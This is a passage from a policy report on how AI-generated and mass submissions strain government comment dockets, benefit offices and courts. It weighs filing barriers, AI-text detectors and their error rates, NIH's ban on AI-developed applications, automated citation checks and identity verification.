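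The Office of Management and Budget's proposed regulation received far fewer than the 500,000 comments reported. When people attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, they could indicate that it contained comments from more than one person and enter how many. The site added whatever number they entered, up to 999,999, to the public total. Haddad and Marcum (2026) tested this in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, using a Bureau of Land Management docket that had 310 comments. They submitted one comment and entered 999,999, and the next day the site showed more than a million.

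The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026. Six days later it rewrote the description of the total to make clear that it counts submissions, including unpublished ones. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, worked out the dates from archived copies of the site. They don't know whether their test prompted the change. GSA did not correct the totals on older dockets, some of which are still far above the number of comments that anyone can read:

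| Docket | Received | Posted | Probable reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management, wilderness planning | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Mostly Haddad and Marcum's test |
| OMB, grant rules | 496,606 | 164,654 | Inflated entries on the form |
| Federal Aviation Administration, repairs to one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Inflated entry, though unproven |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | The agency posts one copy of each form letter |

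Haddad and Marcum first guessed that the true number of comments on the grant rules was close to the roughly 50,000 OMB had posted by mid-July. OMB eventually posted more than three times as many, but the press figure was still about three times too high. Haddad and Marcum also compared the two counts for 300 randomly chosen proposed rules and found that most matched closely, which suggests that few people used the flaw. Anyone who did would have made a rule look more controversial without adding support to either side, because the total does not separate comments for and against.

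### Official responses

ACUS adopted its recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments in June 2021, six weeks after James published her findings. Under the recommendation, agencies may invite the organiser of a mass comment campaign to send one comment with many signatures, and may post a single example of identical letters if they still count every copy in the total. They should flag comments they know were computer-generated. People whose names appear on comments they did not send should be able to have those comments removed or made anonymous, even after the deadline. ACUS also recommends software that groups duplicates and a test to check that the sender is human.

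The recommendation is only advice, and parts of it depend on things that agencies find difficult. It asks them to flag machine-generated comments "to the extent feasible", which leaves them with little to do if they cannot recognise the text. The right to have a false comment removed helps only people who find out about the comment, and ACUS leaves agencies free not to notify them. Posting one copy of identical letters keeps a docket readable, but ACUS acknowledges that the other senders cannot easily check that their comments arrived. As the EPA's figures show, it also produces a gap between comments received and comments posted that looks much like tampering. ACUS deliberately left open how much weight an agency should give to the number of comments.

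In August 2025, GSA took the more forceful step of switching off the POST API, a Regulations.gov channel through which other software could file comments. It left the public form open. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025) explains that advocacy groups had used the API to pass on comments collected on their own websites or by email. One clear advantage of the change is that every campaign comment must now go through a form designed to check that a human is using it, so a firm with a list of copied names can no longer send them all through the API.

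Genuine campaigns lost their easiest way to take part. In February 2026, EveryAction, a program that many advocacy groups use, introduced a workaround. A supporter fills in the group's form, copies the text, follows a link to Regulations.gov, pastes the comment there and submits it. Previously the software did everything after the first step. Frontanes (2026), in *EveryAction*, tells customers that the new process does not guarantee that a supporter finishes, but gives no figure for how many drop out, so the number of lost comments is unknown. If 10,000 people filled in a group's form and three in ten gave up, the agency would receive 3,000 fewer sincere comments and could not tell that they were missing. The extra steps are probably hardest for people who use a phone or are not confident online.

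Large campaigns have continued since the closure. OMB posted its 164,654 comments on the grant rules about a year afterwards. The closure may instead have made more work for agency staff, since ACUS said in 2021 that the channel helped agencies manage large batches from organisations they could identify. A reader who replied to Haddad and Marcum raised a related objection to changing the comment count. The reader argued that if a joint letter no longer adds its signatures to the total, organisers who want a high number will tell each supporter to file separately, leaving officials with more to sort through. This reader had checked attachments from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and found no inflated numbers from legitimate organisations. The reader proposed letting organisations upload comments in bulk if they give a tax number. An organisation that invented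 supporters would then risk its reputation, unlike a student with a script. But Broadband for America was also identifiable, and it relied on contractors who lied about consent, so bulk uploads would still need spot checks with the people named.

A California state senate bill, SB 1159, would let public bodies ignore AI-generated feedback and would specify that "member of the public" does not include AI systems, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. The bill would help with software that comments on its own behalf, but it would be harder to apply to a resident who signs a letter that a chatbot drafted. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that wants the South Coast emails investigated, told the magazine that fake comments make all comments less credible, and that the barriers agencies put up in response discourage real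 people from taking part.

In Congress, Representative Higgins of Louisiana introduced H.R. 9643 in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), as the bill is titled, would require agencies to do the following:

- check "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment
- label comments that belong to a mass campaign, where they can reasonably identify them
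- show how many copies they received, if they post only one example
- publish a policy on how they post and consider mass and computer-generated comments

The bill describes mass comments as a vital part of the process and would not change how agencies weigh them, which protects genuine campaigns from losing influence because of a label. The bill's main weakness is that checking for a human sender does not establish that the sender is the person named on the comment. The check might have stopped the student's software in 2017, but a worker typing in names from a marketing list would pass it. The label is also limited, because the bill defines a mass comment as one of many "identical, or substantively identical" comments. An honest campaign that sends a form letter would get the label, while a campaign that uses AI to give each supporter different arguments might not.

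The bill's deadlines would also require agencies to write their policies on computer-generated comments before they had advice on how to recognise them. Agencies would have a year to adopt a policy, but Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office would have two years to issue a report with that advice.

ACUS has returned to the subject with a new project on how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments, including their use of contractors and AI, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). In October 2026 it asked the public for views by 28 December (PRIA's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026)). Its members are due to consider the resulting recommendations in December 2027 or June 2028.

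## Who gives up when filing is made harder

When GSA switched off the channel that advocacy groups used for comments, nobody measured how many of their supporters gave up, or who they were. Economists have studied who gives up in benefit programmes, where people have to fill in a form, queue or travel to an office to get money. They disagree about whether the hassle keeps out the people who need the money least or those who need it most.

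### When a barrier sorts well

The hopeful view, that harder filing deters the people who need the benefit least, goes back to Nichols and Zeckhauser's *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). They call a requirement an ordeal if it burdens the applicant and helps nobody, as a tedious procedure does. In their example, two people are eligible for a benefit that is worth 100 units of wellbeing to one and 10 to the other. If applying takes 11 units of effort, only the needier person applies, so the agency can tell them apart without examining either.

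The effort an ordeal demands is wasted, so imposing one is worthwhile only if the savings do some good. In another of Nichols and Zeckhauser's examples, a limit on what recipients may earn deters impostors so well that the government can raise the payment from 1.25 units to 1.575, and the recipients end up better off despite the limit. An office with a backlog saves reading time, and the filers who get through gain only if the office uses that time to decide their cases faster or more carefully.

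The argument also depends on who bears the cost. Restrictions, they write, "must impose substantially greater costs on impostors than on intended recipients". An equal cost can work too, as in the example of the two applicants, if the intended recipients have more to gain. In terms of the filing model, a person's margin is the expected benefit minus the existing cost of filing. A barrier that costs the person a further amount b makes them give up if:

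b > p × B − c

The barrier sorts well when b is smaller than the margin of the people the office wants to hear from and larger than everyone else's.

In the earlier example of the tenant and the speculator, AI has now cut the cost of filing to $50. The tenant's claim is worth $180, which leaves a margin of $130. The speculator's claim is worth $100, which leaves $50.

| New barrier | Cost to tenant | Cost to speculator | Who still files |
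|---|---|---|---|
| A form that is equally tiresome for both | $80 | $80 | Tenant |
| A form in legal English, which the tenant reads slowly and the speculator knows well | $140 | $20 | Speculator |
| An equally tiresome form, but the speculator's prize is $10,000 instead of $5,000 | $140 | $140 | Speculator |

In the last row, the speculator's margin has risen to $150, so any barrier that costs both people the same will stop the tenant first. This problem is likely to be worse in courts than in benefit offices, because a poor person usually values a benefit payment more than a rich person does, but the size of a legal claim is a poor guide to its merit.

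Nichols and Zeckhauser concede that two-person examples probably overstate the gains, and that any real restrictions will turn away some intended recipients and let in some impostors. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, add that the same model can give the opposite result if the barrier takes mental effort instead of time. Waiting an hour in a queue costs well-paid people more in lost wages, but a confusing form is a bigger obstacle for people who struggle with forms.

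### What happened when the barrier changed

The best evidence for ordeals comes from 400 Indonesian villages that were about to join a cash programme for roughly the poorest 5% of households. The programme paid an average of $130 a year for up to six years. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (*Self-Targeting*, 2016) split the villages at random. In half, officials followed their usual procedure of listing households that might be poor, visiting them, and enrolling those that passed a test based on about 30 questions on their homes and possessions. In the other half, people had to travel to a registration site, queue, and take the same test there. Applying cost the average household about $1.70 in time and money.

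Poorer households were much more likely to apply. The application rate was 61% at the 5th percentile of spending, 39% in the middle and 10% near the top. Among the poorest households, 16% received the benefit in villages that required an application, compared with 7% in the other villages. In the richer half of the population, 1% received it in villages that required an application, compared with 2.5% in the others.

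This comparison makes the barrier look somewhat better than it was, because the usual procedure never interviewed many poor households. Alatas and colleagues also simulated a programme that tested everyone at home. Compared with that, requiring an application still kept out more of the better-off, but it no longer helped the poorest and may have excluded more of them. Making people travel farther to apply did not help either. The researchers had placed some registration sites about 1.6 kilometres closer than others, again at random, and the closer sites drew 15% more applicants, with no detectable difference between rich and poor.

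The researchers' model attributes most of the sorting to better-off households staying at home because they expected to fail the test, not to the higher value of their time. The time needed to apply may not deter them more than the poor, since they may own faster transport and, as the 2013 working-paper version by Alatas and colleagues points out, losing the same sum hurts a poor household more. A household in the middle of the scale had a 3.6% chance of passing. Even that chance was worth more than $1.70, so these households must have underestimated it or disliked applying more than its measured cost suggests.

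Deshpande and Li found nearly the reverse in the United States, where the Social Security Administration closed 118 local offices. The offices help people apply for disability benefits but do not decide who is disabled enough to receive them. Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later. Applications fell by 10% and awards by 16%. They count a barrier as improving the mix of applicants if the share who succeed goes up, which requires:

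(1 + change in awards) ÷ (1 + change in applications) > 1

Here the result is 0.84 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.93. For every ten people who gave up and would have failed, about 34 who would have won also gave up.

People with the most severe conditions mostly kept applying. Applications fell most, by 34%, among people whom an examiner would have refused at first but who would have won on appeal. They fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. These figures rely on the assumption that a closure does not change how examiners classify the same person. If people sent in worse applications because nobody helped them, some of the missing awards would have gone to people who applied but were turned down, and the closure would still have harmed them.

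Whether the closures did more harm than good depends on who should receive disability payments. Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures' social costs were 5.4 times their benefits under the government's own standard of disability, but that the closures were a net gain if only the most severely disabled count as deserving.

*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) tested the effect of lowering barriers to applying, rather than raising them. The study covered about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. They were randomly assigned to receive a letter saying they probably qualified, a letter and an offer of help with the application by phone, or neither. Nine months later, 11% of those who received only the letter had enrolled, compared with 18% of those also offered help and 6% of those who received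 neither.

The new enrollees were less needy. The monthly benefit, which falls as income rises, averaged $146 among people who enrolled without any contact, $115 among those who enrolled after a letter alone, and $101 among those offered help. If 6% of each group would have enrolled anyway, these averages imply that the additional enrollees received roughly $80 a month. They were also healthier than the usual applicants. Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict this, since the old barrier had kept out people with less to gain.

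However, about three-quarters of applications succeeded in all three groups, so the help did not bring in many more people who failed to qualify. It also missed the roughly 70% of letter recipients who never called, and they looked needier than those who did.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Deshpande and Li ask mainly whether applicants qualify, while Finkelstein and Notowidigdo ask how needy the successful ones are. The help in Pennsylvania did no damage by the first measure, but by the second it made targeting worse, because successful applicants were less needy on average. A court that wants to hear every valid claim should use the first measure, because a tenant owed $300 has as much right to a judgment as one owed $3,000. A research funder with a fixed budget has more reason to rank its applicants.

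The yardstick cannot explain everything, because the Indonesian barrier deterred the better-off while the American closures hit people with low earnings and little schooling hardest. A more important difference is probably that better-off Indonesians could tell they would fail the test. It asked about visible things such as roofs and motorbikes, and before registration opened, facilitators held village meetings to explain that the programme was for the very poor and to describe the sort of questions people would be asked. An American with a bad back and depression would find it much harder to predict what an examiner will decide. The Americans most likely to give up were those with good cases that they could have won only on appeal.

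Applicants in Indonesia also had less to do, because an official asked the questions and wrote down the answers. Disability applicants have to complete long forms about their treatment and work history, and the closures took away the staff who helped with them.

Courts resemble the disability programme more than the Indonesian one, because people without lawyers are poor judges of their own cases and filing is mostly paperwork. A harder form would therefore probably deter some people with good claims. It would be safer for an office to copy the Indonesian meetings and explain in plain language, before anyone starts a form, who qualifies and what evidence they need. Some people with no chance of success would then drop out, without extra work for everyone else.

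### Which costs AI lowers, and for whom

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study how people deal with government, start from the applicant's experience instead of the agency's need to sort applicants. In *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (2025), they define an administrative burden as the experience of a policy as onerous, and they too divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs include finding out that a service exists. They argue that these burdens can defeat a programme's purpose, because the people with the greatest needs often have the fewest resources for coping with them.

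Chatbots reduce learning costs most directly, by explaining the rules and checking a person's situation against them. They also reduce the writing that compliance requires. They help much less with the rest of compliance, since a chatbot cannot produce a payslip that an employer never issued or attend a medical examination. Schmitz and colleagues describe other tools that could gather documents, track deadlines, and handle rejections and follow-up calls, which would reduce psychological costs as well. People still do most of that work themselves.

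A chatbot helps only people who ask it for help. In Pennsylvania's experiment, fewer than a third of people responded to an offer of free, competent help, even though the state had written to tell them they probably qualified. A chatbot sends no such letter, so it doesn't help people who don't know that a benefit exists, and people without an internet connection can't use it.

The American court figures fit this pattern. As self-represented suits increased, the share of plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell, so the new plaintiffs were probably somewhat better off than the people who already sued without a lawyer. They may still have had good claims that they could not afford to bring before.

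The average burden can therefore fall while the gap between people widens. *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality?* (Herd and Moynihan, 2023) describes how burdens in American benefit programmes fell on average over the past 30 years but became more unequal. AI could have the same effect on the burden of filling in forms. When everyone had to write their own statement, a demand for three pages of legal argument slowed nearly everybody down. Now a chatbot user can meet that demand in a few minutes, so an office that adds it to reduce its queue will mostly lose people who do not use chatbots.

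### When the filer is software or a paid operator

Ordeal theory assumes that each applicant makes the effort once, for themselves. But an operator who files hundreds of submissions can learn the rules once and reuse the work. Suppose the example office introduces a form that takes two hours to complete, and that everyone's time is worth $20 an hour. One of its heavy filers, who sends 200 submissions a month, spends ten hours writing software to fill in the form.

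| New barrier | Cost to a person filing once | Cost to the heavy filer in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour form | $40 | $200, or $1 per submission |
| $5 fee per submission | $5 | $1,000, or $5 per submission |
| Limit of ten submissions a month per person | Nothing | 190 submissions blocked, unless the filer uses other names |

The form's burden per submission is 40 times as great for the ordinary person as for the heavy filer, and from the second month the heavy filer has almost no burden. This is the opposite of what Nichols and Zeckhauser's condition requires. Waiting periods have the same defect, because an ordinary person may miss a day's work while waiting, but someone who files with software does not.

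Fees and requirements tied to individual people work better because the burden grows with every submission or extra identity. A $5 fee per comment would have added more than $42 million to the cost of Broadband for America's net neutrality campaign, about ten times what the group spent. But $5 is a larger sacrifice for a poor commenter than for a trade association, and an operator who stands to gain enough will pay it. A per-person limit works only if the office can tell people apart, and the identity checks this requires also shut out some legitimate filers. Requiring people to appear in person stops automated filing, but an operator can pay others to turn up, and the journey is hardest for people who are ill or live far away.

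Paid operators can also have genuine clients. Schmitz and colleagues describe claims companies that file template claims in bulk, for delayed flights or personal injuries, and take a share of the proceeds. Such firms gain customers when filing is harder. Deshpande and Li estimate that after the disability offices closed, the share of applicants with a representative rose from about 5% to almost 9%, while applications from people without one fell by about 14%. An office that makes its form harder in order to discourage bulk filers may push ordinary claimants into paying those filers.

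A long queue is also an ordeal, so leaving it alone does not avoid these problems. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at the remaining offices and only 4% to the longer drive. They also found that in neighbouring areas whose own office stayed open but became busier, visitors waited about three minutes longer and the office took nearly two days longer to process an application. Applications in those areas fell by 4.6% and awards by 9.3%. If a flood of submissions slows an office in the same way, the office will lose some people with good claims even if it never adds a barrier, and the automated submissions will continue.

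## Detecting and banning machine-written text

Making a form harder burdens everyone who files, including people with good claims. A filter that refused only machine-written text would avoid this, but only if the office could recognise such text. People could not reliably do this even before ChatGPT. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. His software submitted them to a federal website, where they made up 55% of the comments on the plan. Weiss then trained 108 people on easier examples and asked them to tell his comments from human ones. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing (*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, 2019). He told the agency about the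 test and withdrew the comments.

### What a detector measures

Detection software looks for habits of language models, such as favourite words and sentences of even length. It gives each text a score, often between 0 and 1, and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define the two possible errors, with τ for the threshold:

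false positive rate = Pr(score ≥ τ, given that a person wrote the text)

false negative rate = Pr(score < τ, given that software wrote the text)

If an office raises its detector's threshold, it wrongly accuses fewer people but misses more machine text. Suppose it receives 10,000 submissions, 20% of them machine-written. A detector that catches 90% of those, with a false positive rate of 1%, correctly flags 1,800 submissions and wrongly flags 80 of the 8,000 written by people. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

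| Case | Correct flags | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% machine-written, 90% caught, 1% false positives | 1,800 | 80 | 4% |
| Only 2% machine-written, same detector | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| 20% machine-written, lower threshold (95% caught, 5% false positives) | 1,900 | 400 | 17% |

The detector is equally accurate in the first two rows, but a flag is much less trustworthy in the second because less of the text is machine-written. An office therefore can't judge how far to trust a flag from a vendor's accuracy figures alone. It also needs to know what share of the submissions it receives is machine-written, and it may have wanted the detector in order to find that out.

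Jabarian and Imas suggest first choosing the highest acceptable false positive rate, then setting the threshold to stay within it. At 0.5%, their strict example, a detector would still wrongly accuse 40 of the 8,000 human writers.

### Accuracy on everyday text and on court papers

The same study, from the University of Chicago, provides the most favourable evidence for detectors. It used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, taken from news, blogs, novels, résumés, product reviews and restaurant reviews. Four language models then wrote passages of similar content and length. Pangram, the commercial detector that Shah and Levy later used on federal complaints, wrongly flagged none of the novels or résumés and fewer than 1% of the short reviews. It missed at most 2% of the machine text in any genre. Its two commercial rivals did slightly worse, and a free detector built on an older model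 wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre.

In November 2026, Stanford researchers published *Detection Objection*, a much less reassuring study of court complaints. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and repeats stock phrases, so a detector has less evidence to work with, according to Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California.

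To choose sensible settings, the researchers needed texts whose origin they already knew. They used filings that cited nonexistent court cases, an error that language models make easily and people rarely make. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of cases in which judges have caught such citations. The Stanford team combined nearly 1,000 of these filings with a set of controls to make a benchmark called PhantomDocket, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026).

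The ScoreMix calibration method uses two reference groups: filings with invented citations and filings from before ChatGPT. It converts a detector's scores into an estimate of how many new filings resemble the first group more than the second. By this measure, AI-assisted drafting rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints examined in 2026. Among complaints by people without lawyers, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, while about a third of lawyers' complaints also showed signs of AI. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) notes that the figures leave out debt collection cases.

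If about 35 in every 100 complaints were AI-assisted, the setting that flagged 98 would have wrongly flagged at least 63, and the setting that flagged 10 would have missed at least 25. The estimate of a third is also uncertain, because an invented citation shows that AI supplied the citation but not that it wrote the rest of the document. People who file invented citations are almost by definition careless, and careful users probably leave fewer traces, which is one reason to think the true share is higher.

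The two studies addressed different questions. Jabarian and Imas used no legal texts and compared wholly human passages with wholly machine-written ones, whereas a complaint may mix a litigant's own account with paragraphs from a chatbot and wording from a court form. They also chose each detector's main thresholds using the same passages they tested it on, to show each detector at its best. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, so a setting that suits one kind of writing can be badly wrong for another. Courts and agencies would have to calibrate a detector on their own older files before relying on it.

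Pangram flagged 18% of the early 2026 complaints in Shah and Levy's sample of federal complaints as AI-written. Stanford HAI reports that existing detectors, including Pangram, failed on the filings with invented citations or needed extensive tuning. Pangram flagged almost none of the older complaints in Shah and Levy's sample, so it probably missed AI text more often than it flagged human writing, and the true share for early 2026 may be well above 18%.

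Detectors may also become less accurate when people edit their drafts. Georgetown Law cites a study in which paraphrasing cut one detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Pangram performed well in the Chicago study against StealthGPT, a program that disguises machine text, but Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race and recommend regular public audits.

### The NIH ban on AI-developed applications

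The best-known rule based on authorship comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. Since 25 September 2025 it has refused to consider applications that are "substantially developed by AI" or contain sections that are. According to the notice announcing the rule (NIH, 2025), AI had enabled some lead researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. The same notice introduced a cap of six applications a year, which deals with that problem without having to detect AI-written text.

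The notice does not define "substantially". NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) allows researchers to use AI "in limited aspects to reduce administrative burden". In a May 2026 reminder, NIH (2026) also accepts editing and polishing where the relevant policies allow it, and asks applicants to describe the tools they used. Presumably a researcher may have a chatbot tidy every paragraph but may not have it write the whole proposal. Someone who dictates rough notes on an experiment and asks for three finished pages can't tell from the rule whether this is allowed.

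NIH uses detection technology to enforce the ban, though its notice does not specify a product, threshold, or error rate. If NIH detects AI text after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, which handles research misconduct. It can also disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant. Universities also help enforce the ban. At the University of California, San Francisco, lead researchers must certify that an application is their own work and that AI did not substantially develop any section, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* (2026).

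The certificate probably deters researchers who would lose their careers over a false statement, but it doesn't help NIH identify anyone who signs it falsely. In its 2026 reminder, NIH says it has "occasionally observed challenges" with AI tools but doesn't say how many applications it has refused, so its account doesn't show whether the ban has reduced the workload or how often it has wrongly penalized applicants. A false positive would be especially harmful after an award, when a laboratory has already hired staff.

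The National Science Foundation, another large US funder, has taken a milder approach. It holds researchers responsible for accuracy and originality and encourages them to disclose AI use, according to *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026). Under this policy, reviewers can reject a dull or copied idea without working out whether AI wrote it.

### Court disclosure orders

Some judges require filers to say whether they used AI. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued an early order of this kind in 2023. People appearing before him had to certify either that AI would not draft any part of their filings or that a human would check what it drafted against a reliable legal source. He could strike out the filings of anyone who did not certify this.

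Courts take different approaches to AI use. The Illinois Supreme Court allows it if it complies with existing legal and ethical standards, according to Route Fifty's *As AI-generated fake content mars legal cases, states want guardrails* (2026). North Carolina's Supreme Court has left the matter to local courts, and only one trial court district there has adopted an order on AI, according to Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*. A person without a lawyer may therefore have to find out whether a particular county, or even judge, has a rule.

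Disclosure orders rely on filers' honesty. A judge can easily see that a certificate is missing but will rarely know that one is false unless a citation in the filing turns out to be invented. Many self-represented litigants do not know that chatbots invent cases, so they may sign in good faith and still file invented citations.

Lawyers and litigants have kept filing invented citations despite standing orders, ethics opinions and training for lawyers, according to Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*. By November 2026, courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, most of them about people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. This total does not show that the orders failed, because AI use grew at the same time and the number might have been higher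 without them. A fair test would compare similar courts with and without an order.

### Legitimate users of machine-written text

Even perfect detection would not solve the main problem with these rules, which is that a machine-written submission can be legitimate. Suppose the example office has a detector that never errs, and that its heavy filers and senders using false names all write with AI. If the office refused machine-written text, its load would fall from 7,500 submissions to 1,500, and it would clear its queue easily. But it would also reject all 1,000 of its genuine new claimants, who are 40% of the people with a real matter of their own. They filed only because AI had made the writing manageable, so the ban would keep them out again.

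The ban would work less well against the high-volume operators it was aimed at than against ordinary claimants. An operator who sends 200 submissions a month has good reason to learn how to disguise the text, or can go back to an old template. A claimant who files once has probably never heard of a detector, and so is less likely to do either.

AI-like prose is also a poor guide to merit. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, judges dismissed flagged complaints more often than others, but a court that refused every flagged complaint would have turned away the 39% that judges did not dismiss. Pfefferkorn, who was not involved in the Stanford study, told Focal News that using AI to draft a document "doesn't imply anything about quality". Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, pointed out that AI could improve complaints by people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge.

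False positives may also fall heavily on people writing in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors of that period treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller, more predictable vocabulary. Using ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary reduced the share flagged to about 12%.

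Newer work suggests that detectors can avoid this bias. Yang Jiang and colleagues (2024) built their own detectors using essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, and found near-perfect accuracy and no bias against non-native speakers. But exam essays are written in response to set questions under the same conditions, which makes them easier to classify than letters to a tribunal. An agency that buys a detector should ask for its false positive rate on the kind of documents the agency receives from second-language writers.

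A detector's overall rate of false flags can hide a much higher rate for some groups of writers. In the earlier example of 10,000 submissions, suppose 800 of the 8,000 human writers use English as a second language. If the detector wrongly flags 61% of them and 1% of the other human writers, it flags 488 second-language writers and 72 others, so one-tenth of the human writers receive 87% of the false flags.

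### Checking citations instead of authorship

An office can check a submission's contents without determining whether a person or a machine wrote it. A court, for example, can check whether the cited cases exist and support the argument. Otherwise, a judge or the opposing side may spend hours looking for a case that a chatbot invented. The check also treats human and machine errors the same way.

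Better models have not yet removed the need to check citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting requests to eight successive models from the free version of ChatGPT. The share of false citations fell from about 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

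Liu and colleagues then tested whether AI could do the checking. They took excerpts from appeal briefs written before ChatGPT and planted errors of five kinds:

- a case that does not exist
- a real reference attached to the wrong case name
- a wrong page number
- an altered quotation
- a false account of what the court decided

An AI agent looked up each reference in a legal database, compared the case name, and searched the judgment for the quotation and the ruling. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, describes an earlier run in which OpenAI's GPT-5 caught all the invented cases and 97% of the mismatched names. In the later paper, GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the false accounts of rulings, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers, because free databases often lack the official page numbering.

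For every 100 planted errors, GPT-5 found about 84 and raised roughly 122 false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, working in the company's Claude Code software, found about 63 and raised about 20 false alarms. Today's leading models are newer than both and may do better. At these error rates, a flag is enough reason for a clerk to check a citation, but not to reject a filing.

Some false alarms come from gaps in the databases. CourtListener, a free archive of American court opinions, returned no result for 132 of the genuine citations in the test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly marked 66% of these as false, and GPT-5 marked 25%. An automatic check could therefore reject a real but obscure case, and the litigant who cited it might be unable to afford the commercial database that would prove it exists. Canada has less of this problem because its free database, CanLII, covers courts across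 the country. One Canadian tribunal has said that "a simple search on CanLII" is enough to check a case.

Such a tool is fairest when used before or at filing. Liu and colleagues propose that courts screen for likely errors at that stage and give people without lawyers instructions and free tools for checking citations themselves. According to Hicks, the Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener, already offers such tools. If the court lets filers correct a citation or explain where the case can be found, they can resolve a false alarm in a few minutes instead of at a hearing. The check also helps people who wrote their own papers, since the agent found more than ten citation mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs.

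Research funders could run a similar check on the references in grant applications, where NIH also worries about invented sources. The check would be of little use to a benefits office or in a rulemaking docket, because most claims and comments cite nothing. It also doesn't limit volume, since a person who files 200 complaints a month can pass every check by citing real cases.

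## Identity verification

An office that wants to limit how often a person files must be able to tell people apart. The checks range from a puzzle on a web page to a scan of a passport and a face. Some show only that a human is at the keyboard, while others show that a name belongs to the person using it or that the person has not already filed under another name.

### From a puzzle to a national identity

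| Check | What it stops | Cost to an honest filer | How a determined sender gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Simple scripts | Seconds, more for people with poor sight | Uses better software, or pays people to solve the puzzles |
| Confirmed email | Use of a stranger's name with the stranger's real address | A minute, if the message arrives | Creates new addresses |
| Phone number | Mass creation of free accounts | A minute and a phone | Rents numbers |
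| Document and face check | Invented names | Several minutes, a camera and valid papers | Uses stolen papers, or pays real people |
| National digital identity | Invented names and second identities | Little, after enrolment | Borrows or steals someone's login |
| Personhood credential | Second identities, without revealing a name | Little, after enrolment | Rents someone's credential |

A CAPTCHA is a small test that software is supposed to fail, such as picking out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs. GSA tried Google's version on Regulations.gov to manage software-generated comments, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. Schmitz and colleagues note that such tests no longer reliably distinguish people from machines. When comments flooded a consultation on energy policy, Japanese authorities blocked submissions by internet address, which is a cruder method. Everyone in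 a library or an office may share one address, so blocking one sender can block the others too.

With email confirmation, an office sends a link to the address on each submission and accepts the submission only after someone clicks it. Staff at the South Coast air district wrote to 172 supposed senders after their emails had arrived, but confirmation links would have let them check with every supposed sender before accepting the emails. This method stops a forger only if the forger gives the victim's real address. Anyone who owns a web domain can create thousands of email addresses at almost no cost and click the links themselves.

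Requiring a phone number makes fake submissions more expensive, because a sender has to rent each number. Broadband for America's campaign against net neutrality spent just under 50 cents on each fake comment. If renting a number costs 25 cents, a phone check would have raised the campaign's costs by about half, which a trade association could easily afford. The check would also miscount honest people, since some families share a phone.

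A document and face check is much more demanding. The filer photographs a driving licence or passport and then takes a selfie. Software checks whether the document is genuine, whether the two faces match, and whether the selfie shows a live person rather than a picture. An invented name fails because it has no document. To file under 100 names, a sender needs 100 sets of stolen or forged papers and matching faces, or 100 people willing to help.

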